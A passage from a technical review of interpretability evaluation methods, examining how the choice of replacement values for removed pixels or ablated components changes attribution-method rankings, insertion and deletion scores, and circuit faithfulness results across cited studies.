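| Deletion area, x₂ first | 8.25 | 10.5 |
| Insertion area, x₁ first | 8.25 | 10.5 |
| Insertion area, x₂ first | 4.75 | 11.5 |

Both tests favour putting x₁ first when the replacement values are zeros and x₂ first when they are means, even though the model and input are the same. Neither researcher has made a mistake. x₁ accounts for most of the output, but nearly all of that is what x₁ would contribute in a typical case.

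The choice of replacement value also favours particular attribution methods. The plain gradient gives scores of 1 and 3, so it wins with means and loses with zeros. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives scores of 10 and 3, so that method wins with zeros and loses with means. Integrated gradients wins in both cases if its reference input equals the replacement value, so using the same default for both gives it an advantage.

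Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured a similar advantage for Shapley values on a ResNet50. Their test filled removed patches by extending the surrounding pixels inwards. Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same filling and 0.40 when computed with the dataset's mean colour, where higher is better. The next best method scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked first even with the mismatched filling.

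### Eleven replacement schemes on one network

On real networks, changing the replacement can change which method scores best. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they replaced pixels with uniform noise, the gradient method had the best deletion score (20.2) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the layers, had the worst (25.2). When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP had the best score (19.3, against 23.0 for the gradient method).

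In a larger comparison, *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet images. They ran the test with each of eleven replacement schemes, which fall into four groups.

| Group | What replaces the removed pixels |
|---|---|
| Single value | Zero, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset |
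| Noise | Uniform or normal noise |
| Local | The image's own mean colour, or pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area |
| Spectral | The image with the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled |

On the ResNet50, the deletion ranking changed a lot from scheme to scheme. The insertion ranking, which Picard and colleagues tested on 14,000 explanations, changed much less. On a vision transformer, with nine schemes and 6,000 explanations, deletion was just as unstable and insertion was less stable than on the ResNet50. Picard and colleagues present the rankings as charts and don't calculate how closely the rankings agree, so the size of the instability is hard to judge.

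They also argue that the problem is fundamental, because it appears even in linear models. They prove that when deleted features are replaced with zeros, the best deletion order sorts features by w_i x_i, the feature's weight times its value. A feature deleted early stays deleted in all later steps, so the features with the largest contributions should go first. In a linear model, four methods give this order: gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference, RISE, and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop.

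Their second proposition, on noise, has a sign error. They add noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature and conclude that sorting by the plain gradient, w_i, gives the lowest deletion score. But this noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature raises the expected output by w_i/2. The deletion score is therefore lowest when the features with the lowest weights are removed first, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. The proposition would hold if the noise were subtracted. In the example above, x₁ is the better feature to remove first when noise is added, as it is when features are replaced with zeros, but x₂ is better when noise is subtracted.

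The proposition also doesn't match the experiments, which replace a pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. In a linear model, replacing a pixel with uniform noise has the same expected effect as setting it to ½, so the best order sorts by w_i(x_i − ½). Neither the gradient nor gradient times input gives that order in general. The broader conclusion still holds because the two-feature example shows a reversal without any noise.

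### When the two tests carry the same information

In the linear example, the insertion and deletion areas for the same order add up to 13 with zeros and to 22 with means. For any additive model, this total is the same for every order if both tests use the same replacement. At each step, insertion has restored the same features that deletion has removed, so the two outputs add up to f(x) + f(x′), where x′ is the fully replaced input. A method that improves on one test therefore improves equally on the other, and both tests rank methods identically.

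Møller and colleagues state a relation that doesn't require additivity. They define an insertion curve, c_ins(i), as the output with the i most important features kept, and a deletion curve as

c_del(i) = 1 − (output with the d − i most important features kept),

where d is the number of features. With a shared replacement, c_ins(i) = 1 − c_del(d − i), so the insertion area is 1 minus the deletion area. The two curves use exactly the same images.

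However, this formula removes the least important features first, although their text describes removing the most important first. The usual deletion test removes the most important first, so it uses different images from the insertion test and can give extra information when features interact. Suppose a network recognises a dog if it sees either the ears or the nose, and ignores the background. One method ranks the parts as ears, nose, background, and another as ears, background, nose. Both get the same insertion score because the ears alone are enough for the network to recognise the dog. The first gets a better deletion score because it removes the nose sooner.

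This helps explain the results of Picard and colleagues. If the ResNet50 were additive, insertion would be exactly as unstable as deletion under the same schemes. The difference in stability must therefore come from interactions between pixels, including how the network responds to images with many pixels missing.

### Unnatural images

The main objection to both tests is that partly replaced images are out-of-distribution. A network's output may fall because the image has lost information or because it is unlike the training data, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random ordering among the attribution methods and found that isolated pixels, as well as lost information, contribute to the drop.

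Blücher and colleagues found that when replacements made the network's output collapse quickly, removing patches in random order scored better than established attribution methods, both in tests that remove the most important patches first and in tests that remove the least important first. A random order doesn't depend on the image, so with those replacements the test was probably measuring something other than which patches mattered.

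Picard and colleagues use the same objection to explain why insertion looks stable. They measure how unusual an image is by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. By this measure, 80% of the insertion score comes from strongly out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score comes from images closer to the training data. They argue that, whatever the replacement, insertion starts from such an unusual image that it mainly favors methods that bring the image closer to the training data in the fewest steps.

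This is plausible, but the 80% figures are weak evidence for it. They show where the area accumulates, which may not be where the methods differ. If two deletion curves are identical over the first half and separate in the second, the second half determines the ranking even if it holds little of the area. The percentages also depend on which model output is used. Picard and colleagues define both scores on the logit. Adding 5 to every class's logit would leave every prediction unchanged but spread the area more evenly over the steps.

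One remedy is to retrain the network on images with pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unusual. Hama and colleagues describe a test of this kind, ROAR, and object that the retraining takes a lot of computation. ROAR also evaluates explanations on a retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original.

### Removing information and staying in distribution

Picard and colleagues require a replacement to remove the information in a pixel, which they measure by how far the logits fall, and to keep the image close to the training data. None of the existing schemes they tested does both well, and the ones that remove more information move images further from the training data. Many also fail a simpler check, that the network should not favor any class when given an image made entirely of the replacement. The ResNet50 assigned most of these images to a class with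 high confidence.

Picard and colleagues reject filling the gap with a generative model, which produces a realistic patch to match the surroundings. They give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, and the network's output doesn't fall even though the attribution was right.

Blücher and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from similar measurements. They remove patches in random order and use the area under the class probability curve as a measure of reliability, reasoning that if the output stays high, the network can still use what remains of the image. A diffusion model, the most realistic of their five replacements, scored highest. It also behaved much like a vision transformer's built-in way of leaving out patches, which needs no artificial pixels. Patches from other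 photographs scored poorly because they didn't fit the rest of the image, although each looked natural on its own.

The two groups disagree about what a removal should do. When the output stays high, Picard and colleagues take this to show that the replacement has failed to remove information, while Blücher and colleagues take it to show that the replacement hasn't confused the network. Either can be right, depending on what the test is meant to measure. If the surroundings already imply that a patch contains snow, the patch adds little to what the network could infer without it, but the network may still be using it.

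Picard and colleagues propose a replacement made separately for each network. They start with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, r, and search for the phases φ that make the resulting image produce as little activity as possible in the layer before the output:

φ* = argmin ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖².

Here f_ℓ is the network up to that layer and F⁻¹ converts frequencies back into an image. If the activity reaches zero, the output depends only on the constants in the final layer. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the claim that a grey square may still produce activity in a network even if it looks empty to a person.

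In their measurements, this replacement removes more information than the existing schemes while staying closer to the training data. That is a better compromise, but it doesn't show that the resulting rankings are more accurate. The search may not find the best image, and the constants in the final layer may still favour some classes. The replacement image is also optimised as a whole, whereas most steps of a test mix it with a photograph. Finally, each network gets its own replacement, so a comparison between networks changes both the network and the replacement.

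### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues instead suggest changing the score so that the replacement matters less. They tested six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. Their 40 set-ups combined five replacements, four numbers of patches (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet50. Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23.

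The ranking of three of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the removed patches. When the most important patches were removed first and the gaps were filled from other photographs, integrated gradients came first, LRP second and the gradient third. When a diffusion model filled the gaps, LRP came first, the gradient second and integrated gradients third.

Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the difference between the two areas:

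SRG = (area, least important first) − (area, most important first).

Let R be the area for a random order. Removing the least important patches first can raise the area above R by at most 1 − R, and removing the most important first can lower it below R by at most R. If the replacement makes the output collapse, R is small, so removing the most important patches first can hardly distinguish good methods from bad ones. If the output stays high, R is close to 1, and removing the least important patches first has the same problem. Subtracting the second area from the first cancels R, so a random order gets 0 on average and a perfect method could in principle get 1 under any replacement.

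With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided scores.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet50 with ten replacements and twelve attribution methods, and found that SRG rankings still depended on the replacement. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues hadn't included replacements that remove enough information. This is doubtful, because patches from other photographs sharply reduced the network's confidence in the earlier study. The larger number of methods may matter more. Twelve methods can be ranked in far more ways than six, and closely matched methods have more chances to change order.

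The linear example shows that SRG can't solve the problem completely. With a shared replacement, removing the least important features first produces the same images as insertion, so SRG is the insertion area minus the deletion area. With zeros, ranking x₁ first scores 3.5 and ranking x₂ first scores −3.5. With means, the scores are −1 and 1, so the order that scores higher changes. SRG corrects for how far the output falls overall, but the replacement also changes how much each feature matters relative to the others, and no combination of the two areas can remove that effect.

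### Different replacements for the two tests

SRG needs the same replacement for insertion and deletion, but standard practice uses a different one for each. Møller and colleagues follow the convention of Petsiuk and colleagues, with blur for insertion and zero for deletion, and subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. They also report scores with a shared replacement for three methods on ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier. One of these methods, Ra-NEM, is their own and is trained to optimise the areas.

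| Method | Noise for both | Zero for both | Blur for both | Blur for insertion, zero for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

Møller and colleagues report that the scores vary with the replacement but the ranking appears stable. This is true of the first three columns, but in the last column, which they use for their main comparison, integrated gradients overtakes RISE.

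We can also use the table to calculate scores for the opposite pairing, with zero for insertion and blur for deletion. If all the results come from the same images, the two mixed scores must have the same sum as the zero and blur scores. The opposite pairing would therefore give Ra-NEM 0.259, RISE 0.212 and integrated gradients only 0.019. Using different replacements for the two tests produces a reversal here that doesn't occur with any of the shared replacements, although Møller and colleagues say it reduces the sensitivity to the choice of replacement.

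### Training on the score

A researcher can train a network to produce attributions that maximise the areas used to judge them. Ra-NEM does this with a second network that scores every pixel based on the classifier's internal activity. In each training step, the network keeps the top k pixels for several random values of k, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the original class. Møller and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ImageNet images, choosing the replacement at random from zero, blur and noise.

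Ra-NEM had the highest average mixed score over four classifiers, at 0.494 compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three but only fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. Training a method on the score therefore doesn't guarantee that it will score best. Ra-NEM has to predict an attribution for a new image in one pass, while RISE can run the classifier on that image many times.

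The replacement used in training made little difference. On ConvNeXt, the mixed score was 0.450 after training with blur alone, 0.464 with zero, 0.465 with noise, and 0.468 with all three. Five runs on a ResNet50 with identical settings scored between 0.581 and 0.602, so the ConvNeXt differences may be due to chance. The main ResNet50 result, 0.607, is higher than all five. Changing the replacement used in the evaluation had a larger effect, with Ra-NEM's score ranging from 0.261 to 0.468.

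The number of cutoffs sampled for each training image mattered more than the training replacement. Increasing it from one to eight raised the ResNet50 score from 0.520 to 0.617.

Ra-NEM also needs to replace fewer pixels to change the classifier's prediction, on average 17% of a ResNet50's input compared with 24% for RISE. This test also replaces pixels with zeros, so it is close to what Ra-NEM learned to do. Showing that the attributions identify what the classifier uses would require tests with a known answer.

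### Step size, and logits or probabilities

The size of each group of pixels, or patch, is another setting. In tests by Blücher and colleagues, the number of patches predicted how close a ranking was to the most common one about as well as the type of replacement did. The correlation was 0.57 for both when they removed the most important patches first, and 0.53 for the number of patches and 0.41 for the replacement when they removed the least important first. The number of patches affects more than the step size, because larger patches also change the images the network receives and average the attributions over a wider area.

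Wickstrøm and colleagues varied the step size, the replacement and the scaling of the attributions together, choosing the combination that most favoured a given method. They could make any of three methods come first on a set of chest X-rays, but on ImageNet the gradient method came first in all three attempts. Their results don't isolate the effect of the step size on the ranking, but the step size seems to have a large effect on the scores. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so their standard step of 28 pixels gives 28 steps. If the outputs are probabilities, the total can't exceed about 28, yet some scores are above 50. The scores must therefore be sums not divided by the number of steps, and halving the step size roughly doubles them.

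Researchers must also choose whether to record logits or probabilities. Picard and colleagues use logits and Møller and colleagues use probabilities, but neither compares the two. The choice can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose there are two classes, one with its logit fixed at 0, and removing pixels in three steps takes the other's logit from 10 to −4.

| | After one step | After two steps | Area with logits | Area with probabilities |
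|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 0.81 |
| Method B | 9 | −1 | 3.67 | 0.59 |

A lower score is better, so A does better with logits and B does better with probabilities. A's first step lowers the logit by 6, but the probability stays close to 1. B's second step takes the logit below 0, where the prediction changes, and the probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.27.

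## What replaces a switched-off component in circuit tests

Circuit tests raise the same problem inside the network. To test a circuit, researchers have to replace the output of every component outside it, and zeros, averages and activations from other prompts each remove different information.

### What each ablation removes

Suppose a component outputs a number a, and replacing a with r changes the model's output by w(r − a), where w is a fixed weight. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of a over a set of prompts. The table gives the average squared change in the output, which we call the damage.

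| Ablation | Replacement value | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | w²(σ² + μ²) |
| Mean | μ | w²σ² |
| Resample | a on another prompt, drawn at random | 2w²σ² |
| Optimal | the best constant, which here is μ | w²σ² |

A component that outputs 5 on every prompt has μ = 5 and σ² = 0. With w = 1, the damage is 25 under zero ablation and 0 under mean and resample ablation, so the component looks vital in the first test and idle in the other two. Both results are correct, because later layers depend on receiving the 5, but it carries no information about the prompt. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the component's output at all, while mean and resample ablation test whether it needs the part that varies between prompts.

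What mean ablation removes depends on the dataset. If every prompt calls for a name, the signal that a name comes next is the same throughout, and averaging preserves it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want a name-completion circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given. However, zero ablation is hard to interpret because later layers may malfunction if they receive a value that no input would produce.

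An average can also be a value that the component never takes. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only its square. The square is always 1, so which of the two values the component outputs makes no difference to the answer, and resampling correctly shows no damage. But the mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the square to 0 and makes the component look important.

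Counterfactual ablation does more than remove information, because the paired prompt has a different answer. If a component raises the margin by 3 on the original prompt and lowers it by 3 on the paired one, mean ablation removes the effect and lowers the margin by 3, while counterfactual ablation reverses the effect and lowers the margin by 6.

### A compiled network with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues found an actual example of a constant component in a network built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that researchers know exactly which algorithm it runs. At each position, this network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character, which doesn't vary between inputs. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under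 zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

An earlier benchmark by Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. However, the three search methods it tested all used resample ablation or an approximation to it, so they were penalized for omitting a connection that their ablation couldn't detect. Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with both versions of the correct circuit. All three methods perfectly recovered the version defined by resample ablation, both in this network and in a second compiled one.

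This is the clearest evidence that the replacement value can change which circuit is correct, as well as how well a circuit scores. But the networks are tiny, and the position signal is perfectly constant. In a trained language model, most components' outputs are probably partly constant and partly variable, so the two kinds of ablation would differ more often on how much a component matters than on whether it matters.

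### How a small denominator inflates faithfulness

To see how the replacement value affects the scale of faithfulness, we can rewrite the formula as

f(C) = 1 + (m(C) − m(N)) / D, where D = m(N) − m(∅).

The replacement enters twice, through the circuit's margin, m(C), and through the denominator, D.

D can be very small if the replacement values still contain the answer. Suppose the right answer to every test prompt is "Mary", and a researcher overwrites components with their averages over those prompts. The averages still point to "Mary", so the fully ablated model might have a margin of 5.5 when the full model has 6. If the researcher uses paired prompts with the answer "John", the fully ablated model's margin might be −6. This example assumes that each circuit's own margin is the same in both tests, to isolate the effect of the denominator.

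| Circuit | Margin | Faithfulness with D = 0.5 | Faithfulness with D = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.7 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Y | 6.4 | 1.80 | 1.03 |

Both circuits are within 0.4 of the full model's margin. With the small denominator, X appears to recover less than half of the behaviour and Y to overshoot by 80%, but both look nearly perfect with the large one.

As long as D is positive, the denominator alone can't change which of two circuits ranks higher on one task, because it scales both scores' distances from 1 by the same factor. It can change the ranking when researchers average over several tasks, because a task with D = 0.5 counts 24 times as much per unit of margin as one with D = 12. If D is negative, which happens when the fully ablated model prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, circuits with higher margins get lower scores.

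Some researchers avoid this by dividing the circuit's margin by the full model's margin, with no fully ablated term. A score of 0% then means that the circuit's margin between the answers is zero. But in the "Mary" example, this formula gives an empty circuit a score of 5.5/6, or 92%.

The denominator can also be small on a single prompt. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the average circuit margin by the average full margin gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%, because the second prompt scores 1,000%.

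### Rescoring the name-completion circuit

Miller and colleagues ran the first broad test of how much such choices matter for published circuits, following a narrower comparison by Zhang and Nanda. They list six choices in an ablation test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, what replacement value to use, at which words to use it, whether to destroy the original signal or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

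Miller and colleagues' main example is the best-known circuit in a language model, the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's margin. They ablated whole components, distinguished between word positions, and replaced the ablated outputs with averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test.

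| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though statistically significant only for whole components |
| Ablate at every word position, not just those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
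| Average the percentages for each prompt | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates connections and distinguishes between positions. In that test the median score was well above 100%, which means that the circuit, with everything else replaced, favours the right name more strongly than the intact model does. A small D can't explain this, because the score has no fully ablated term. Either some of the ablated connections normally reduce the model's preference for the right name, or the replacement values themselves favour it.

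The scores also varied widely between prompts, even within a single test. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average close to 100% can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit scores far above 100% with prompts on which it fails. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

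Miller and colleagues argue that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and so to a different account of the algorithm. That is plausible, but rescoring a fixed circuit can't show it, because nobody repeated the search under the new test. The compiled networks provide better support. The rescoring does show that the 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

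Two tests can both treat similarity to the full model's output as success but differ in strictness. The first runs the original prompt and overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, so information about the original can travel only through the circuit. The second runs the other prompt and inserts the circuit's activations from the original. It is less strict because information about the original can then also spread through connections outside the circuit.

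### Fitting the replacement to do least harm

Optimal ablation avoids the choice between zeros and averages. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define its constant for a component as

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. The expectation is over the task's prompts. Because a* has no formula, it is approximated by starting from the average activation and improving it by gradient descent.

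Li and Janson argue that ablation lowers performance in two ways. It deletes information that the model was using, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts later layers into a state that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing. A replacement that lowers performance less without revealing anything about the prompt must involve less spoofing.

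No replacement drawn independently of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than a*. Let g(a) be the expected loss with the component fixed at a. The expected loss under such a replacement is an average of g over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, because the paired prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its activations can still carry useful information.

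Li and Janson compared the methods on single components of GPT-2 Small, using a name-completion task. The table shows how much of the damage measured by each method remains under optimal ablation, for the median component. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Ablation | Share of damage remaining under optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
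|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

If this argument is right, most of the damage that researchers measure with zero, mean or resample ablation comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component. The correlations also show that the methods disagree about which components matter most, and that zero ablation agrees least with the others.

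For whole circuits, they searched for the best circuit separately under each type of ablation. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit's loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits, so a researcher using optimal ablation can reach a given loss with fewer connections. The proof guarantees that optimal ablation does at least as well as mean and resample ablation if the fitting succeeds, but the size of the gaps and the advantage over counterfactual ablation are experimental results.

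Li and Janson also report a circuit with 385 connections, 52% fewer than the closest competitor. The reduction came from their new search method, Uniform Gradient Sampling, and not from optimal ablation, because they found and scored this circuit with counterfactual ablation. They compared Uniform Gradient Sampling with ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues that removes connections one at a time.

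Li and Janson offer the hand-found circuit as further evidence. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% lower than that of the hand-found circuit. Under the other types of ablation, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found one have losses 84% to 85% lower. They reason that people who studied the mechanism closely probably identified the important parts, so a test is better if their circuit comes out as nearly optimal. This assumes that the hand-found circuit is right, and the scores above 100% in the rescoring give some reason to doubt that.

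A low loss under optimal ablation shows only that the circuit can do the task with suitable constants in place of the other components. The circuit may work differently in the intact model, because the fitted constants, though they carry no information about individual prompts, can help the remaining components work without the ones removed. Optimal ablation also doesn't detect the component that always outputs 5, because it replaces the 5 with another 5.

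The replacement can also change where a model seems to store facts. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and overwrote the words for the subject, either with random noise, as an earlier method does, or with a fitted constant. They then restored the original activations in a few layers and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returned. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20% of the lost probability with noise and at most 43% with the constant, the latter at layers 30 to 34. In the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 7% with noise and 2% with the constant.

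The fitted constant removes more of the probability than noise does (22 percentage points against 18), so the denominator doesn't explain the higher peak. But Li and Janson fitted the constant for each group of layers to make the recovery as large as possible, which accounts for part of the higher peak. The low values in the middle layers are better evidence, since the fitting would have tended to raise them too.

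### An advantage that depends on the replacement

In 2026, two studies repeated their main tests with different replacement values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* investigates whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. In its main task, the prompt contains five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model must reproduce the target. The study used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control condition. It ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), producing 75 circuits.

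The circuits for different bands share only some of their connections. To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those that ACDC had selected for only one band. They measured how much accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose on that band and on the others. The table shows the first gain minus the second, so a positive number means that the added connections help their own band more.

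| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 160M | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| 410M | 0.016 | 0.068 | −0.001 |
| 1B | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| 1.4B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.001 |

Under resample ablation, the advantage is small but statistically significant in all five models. It nearly vanishes under zero ablation and isn't significant in any model under mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the advantage probably comes from resampling and that it doesn't show that the model handles the bands differently.

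The results under zero ablation only weakly support this. In the three largest models, zeroing everything outside the circuit brings accuracy below 1%, so the added connections have almost no effect on any band and no advantage could appear. In the smallest model, adding the connections lowers accuracy. Only the 160M model shows a clean contrast, with an advantage of 0.022 under resampling and none under zero ablation.

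For the larger models, however, the advantage is two to four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling. The paper also reports larger standardised effects under mean ablation, so the lack of significance probably reflects fewer or noisier measurements. In an exploratory extension with a fifth band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three runs for every model.

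The same paper repeats the experiment on subject–verb agreement. One model showed a significant advantage under resample ablation but not under the other two ablation types. However, a direct comparison of the three types found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests. As the paper notes, a result that is significant in one test and not in another doesn't show that the tests disagree. The same caution applies to the copying task.

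The paper's broader finding, that connections selected for one band also help the others, is more secure. They help the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own under resampling, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation. But the 66% figure is for the 1.4B model, where about a third of the benefit was specific to one band. In the three largest models, the shared connections alone have almost no accuracy under mean ablation, so the gains there start from close to zero.

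The effect of the replacement also depends on which connections the researcher keeps. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, the three largest models retained 35% to 90% accuracy under zero ablation. When they kept only the selected connections, accuracy was at most 0.5%. Someone who ran only the first test might conclude that zero ablation does little harm.

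### Findings that survive mean ablation

The other 2026 study measured much larger effects, and changing the replacement made little difference to its conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks, including addition, name completion and school science questions, and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They built some circuits from large components (attention heads and whole processing blocks called MLPs) and others from the individual neurons inside the MLPs. For each kind of circuit, they used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation.

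They measured two properties by switching circuits off. Necessity is the accuracy lost when they ablate a circuit, minus the accuracy lost when they ablate a random set of components, matched in size and type, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. They used zero ablation for the main results, then repeated the tests using averages over altered prompts from the task under test as the replacement values. The figures are averages over models and tasks.

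| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both zero and mean ablation, the circuits matter for their tasks on average. With either method, ablating a circuit of large components harms other tasks nearly as much as the circuit's own task, while ablating a circuit of neurons mainly harms its own. The accuracy losses for individual pairs of tasks also correlate closely between the two methods, at 0.97 for components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

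Component circuits under EAP-IG consist largely of MLPs, which may do general work that every task needs. The circuits' necessity rose slightly under mean ablation, which rules out the explanation that they seemed necessary only because later layers rely on a constant output from the MLPs. Mean ablation preserves that constant, so necessity should have fallen sharply if that explanation were correct.

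With RelP, the specificity gap for neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B rose from 17.9 to 29.3 points, putting Gemma ahead of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, whose gap hardly changed. A ranking of models by specificity would so depend on the replacement, but the contrast between neurons and components doesn't. That contrast is about 20 to 35 points in either test, compared with an advantage of about 2 points in the word-frequency study. The random control sets probably help too, because Li and Subramani ablate them the same way as the circuits, so some of the damage from an unnatural replacement cancels out.

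Li and Subramani also found that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, while the same neurons rarely do. The rerun doesn't test this, because measuring recurrence involves no ablation. Recurrence depends on the attribution methods, which always compare each prompt with an altered version. Li and Subramani didn't repeat the tests with activations from individual altered prompts. Such activations can push the model towards a wrong answer, so this counterfactual ablation could give different results even where zero and mean ablation agree.

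### The same replacement in the search and the score

The researchers in these studies changed the replacement value when they tested a circuit. The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues also shows the effect of changing it during the search for a circuit. EAP's formula can take the replacement value from the paired prompt or from an average over the dataset, and the choice affects the order in which connections enter the circuit. MIB then scores both versions with counterfactual ablation.

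On name completion with GPT-2, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it uses paired prompts and 0.29 when it uses averages, where lower is better. The averages must have produced a worse order, at least for this test. MIB scores both versions with the same replacement, so the denominator D is the same for both. Very small circuits are also unlikely to explain the gap, because they have little weight in CMD.

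The reason is probably that the two versions of EAP measure different things. Suppose a component outputs 5 whenever a sentence is about a shop and 0 otherwise. If the original and paired prompts are both about a shop, its activation is 5 on both, and EAP with paired prompts gives its connections a score of zero. The dataset average is lower than 5, so EAP with averages may rank the same connections highly. They then take up places in the circuit, even though counterfactual ablation would leave the component's output unchanged. The search with paired prompts therefore has an advantage when the test also uses paired prompts, much as Shapley values scored better when Blücher and colleagues computed them with the same filling as the deletion test.

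A test that needs no ablation would be fairer. MIB includes one, which uses the synthetic name-completion model mentioned earlier. That model comes from InterpBench, a set of models with known circuits. On this test, the averages ranked the true connections slightly better than paired prompts did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73.

This reversal suggests that the large lead on GPT-2 is partly due to the match between search and score, but one synthetic model is weak evidence. The difference means that the averages correctly order about five more of every 100 pairs of one true and one false connection. If the known circuit had 20 connections, moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would produce the same difference. The result covers a single task, and a network trained to contain a specified circuit may distribute its computation differently from GPT-2. The comparison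 also changes both the model and the measure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring ablation.

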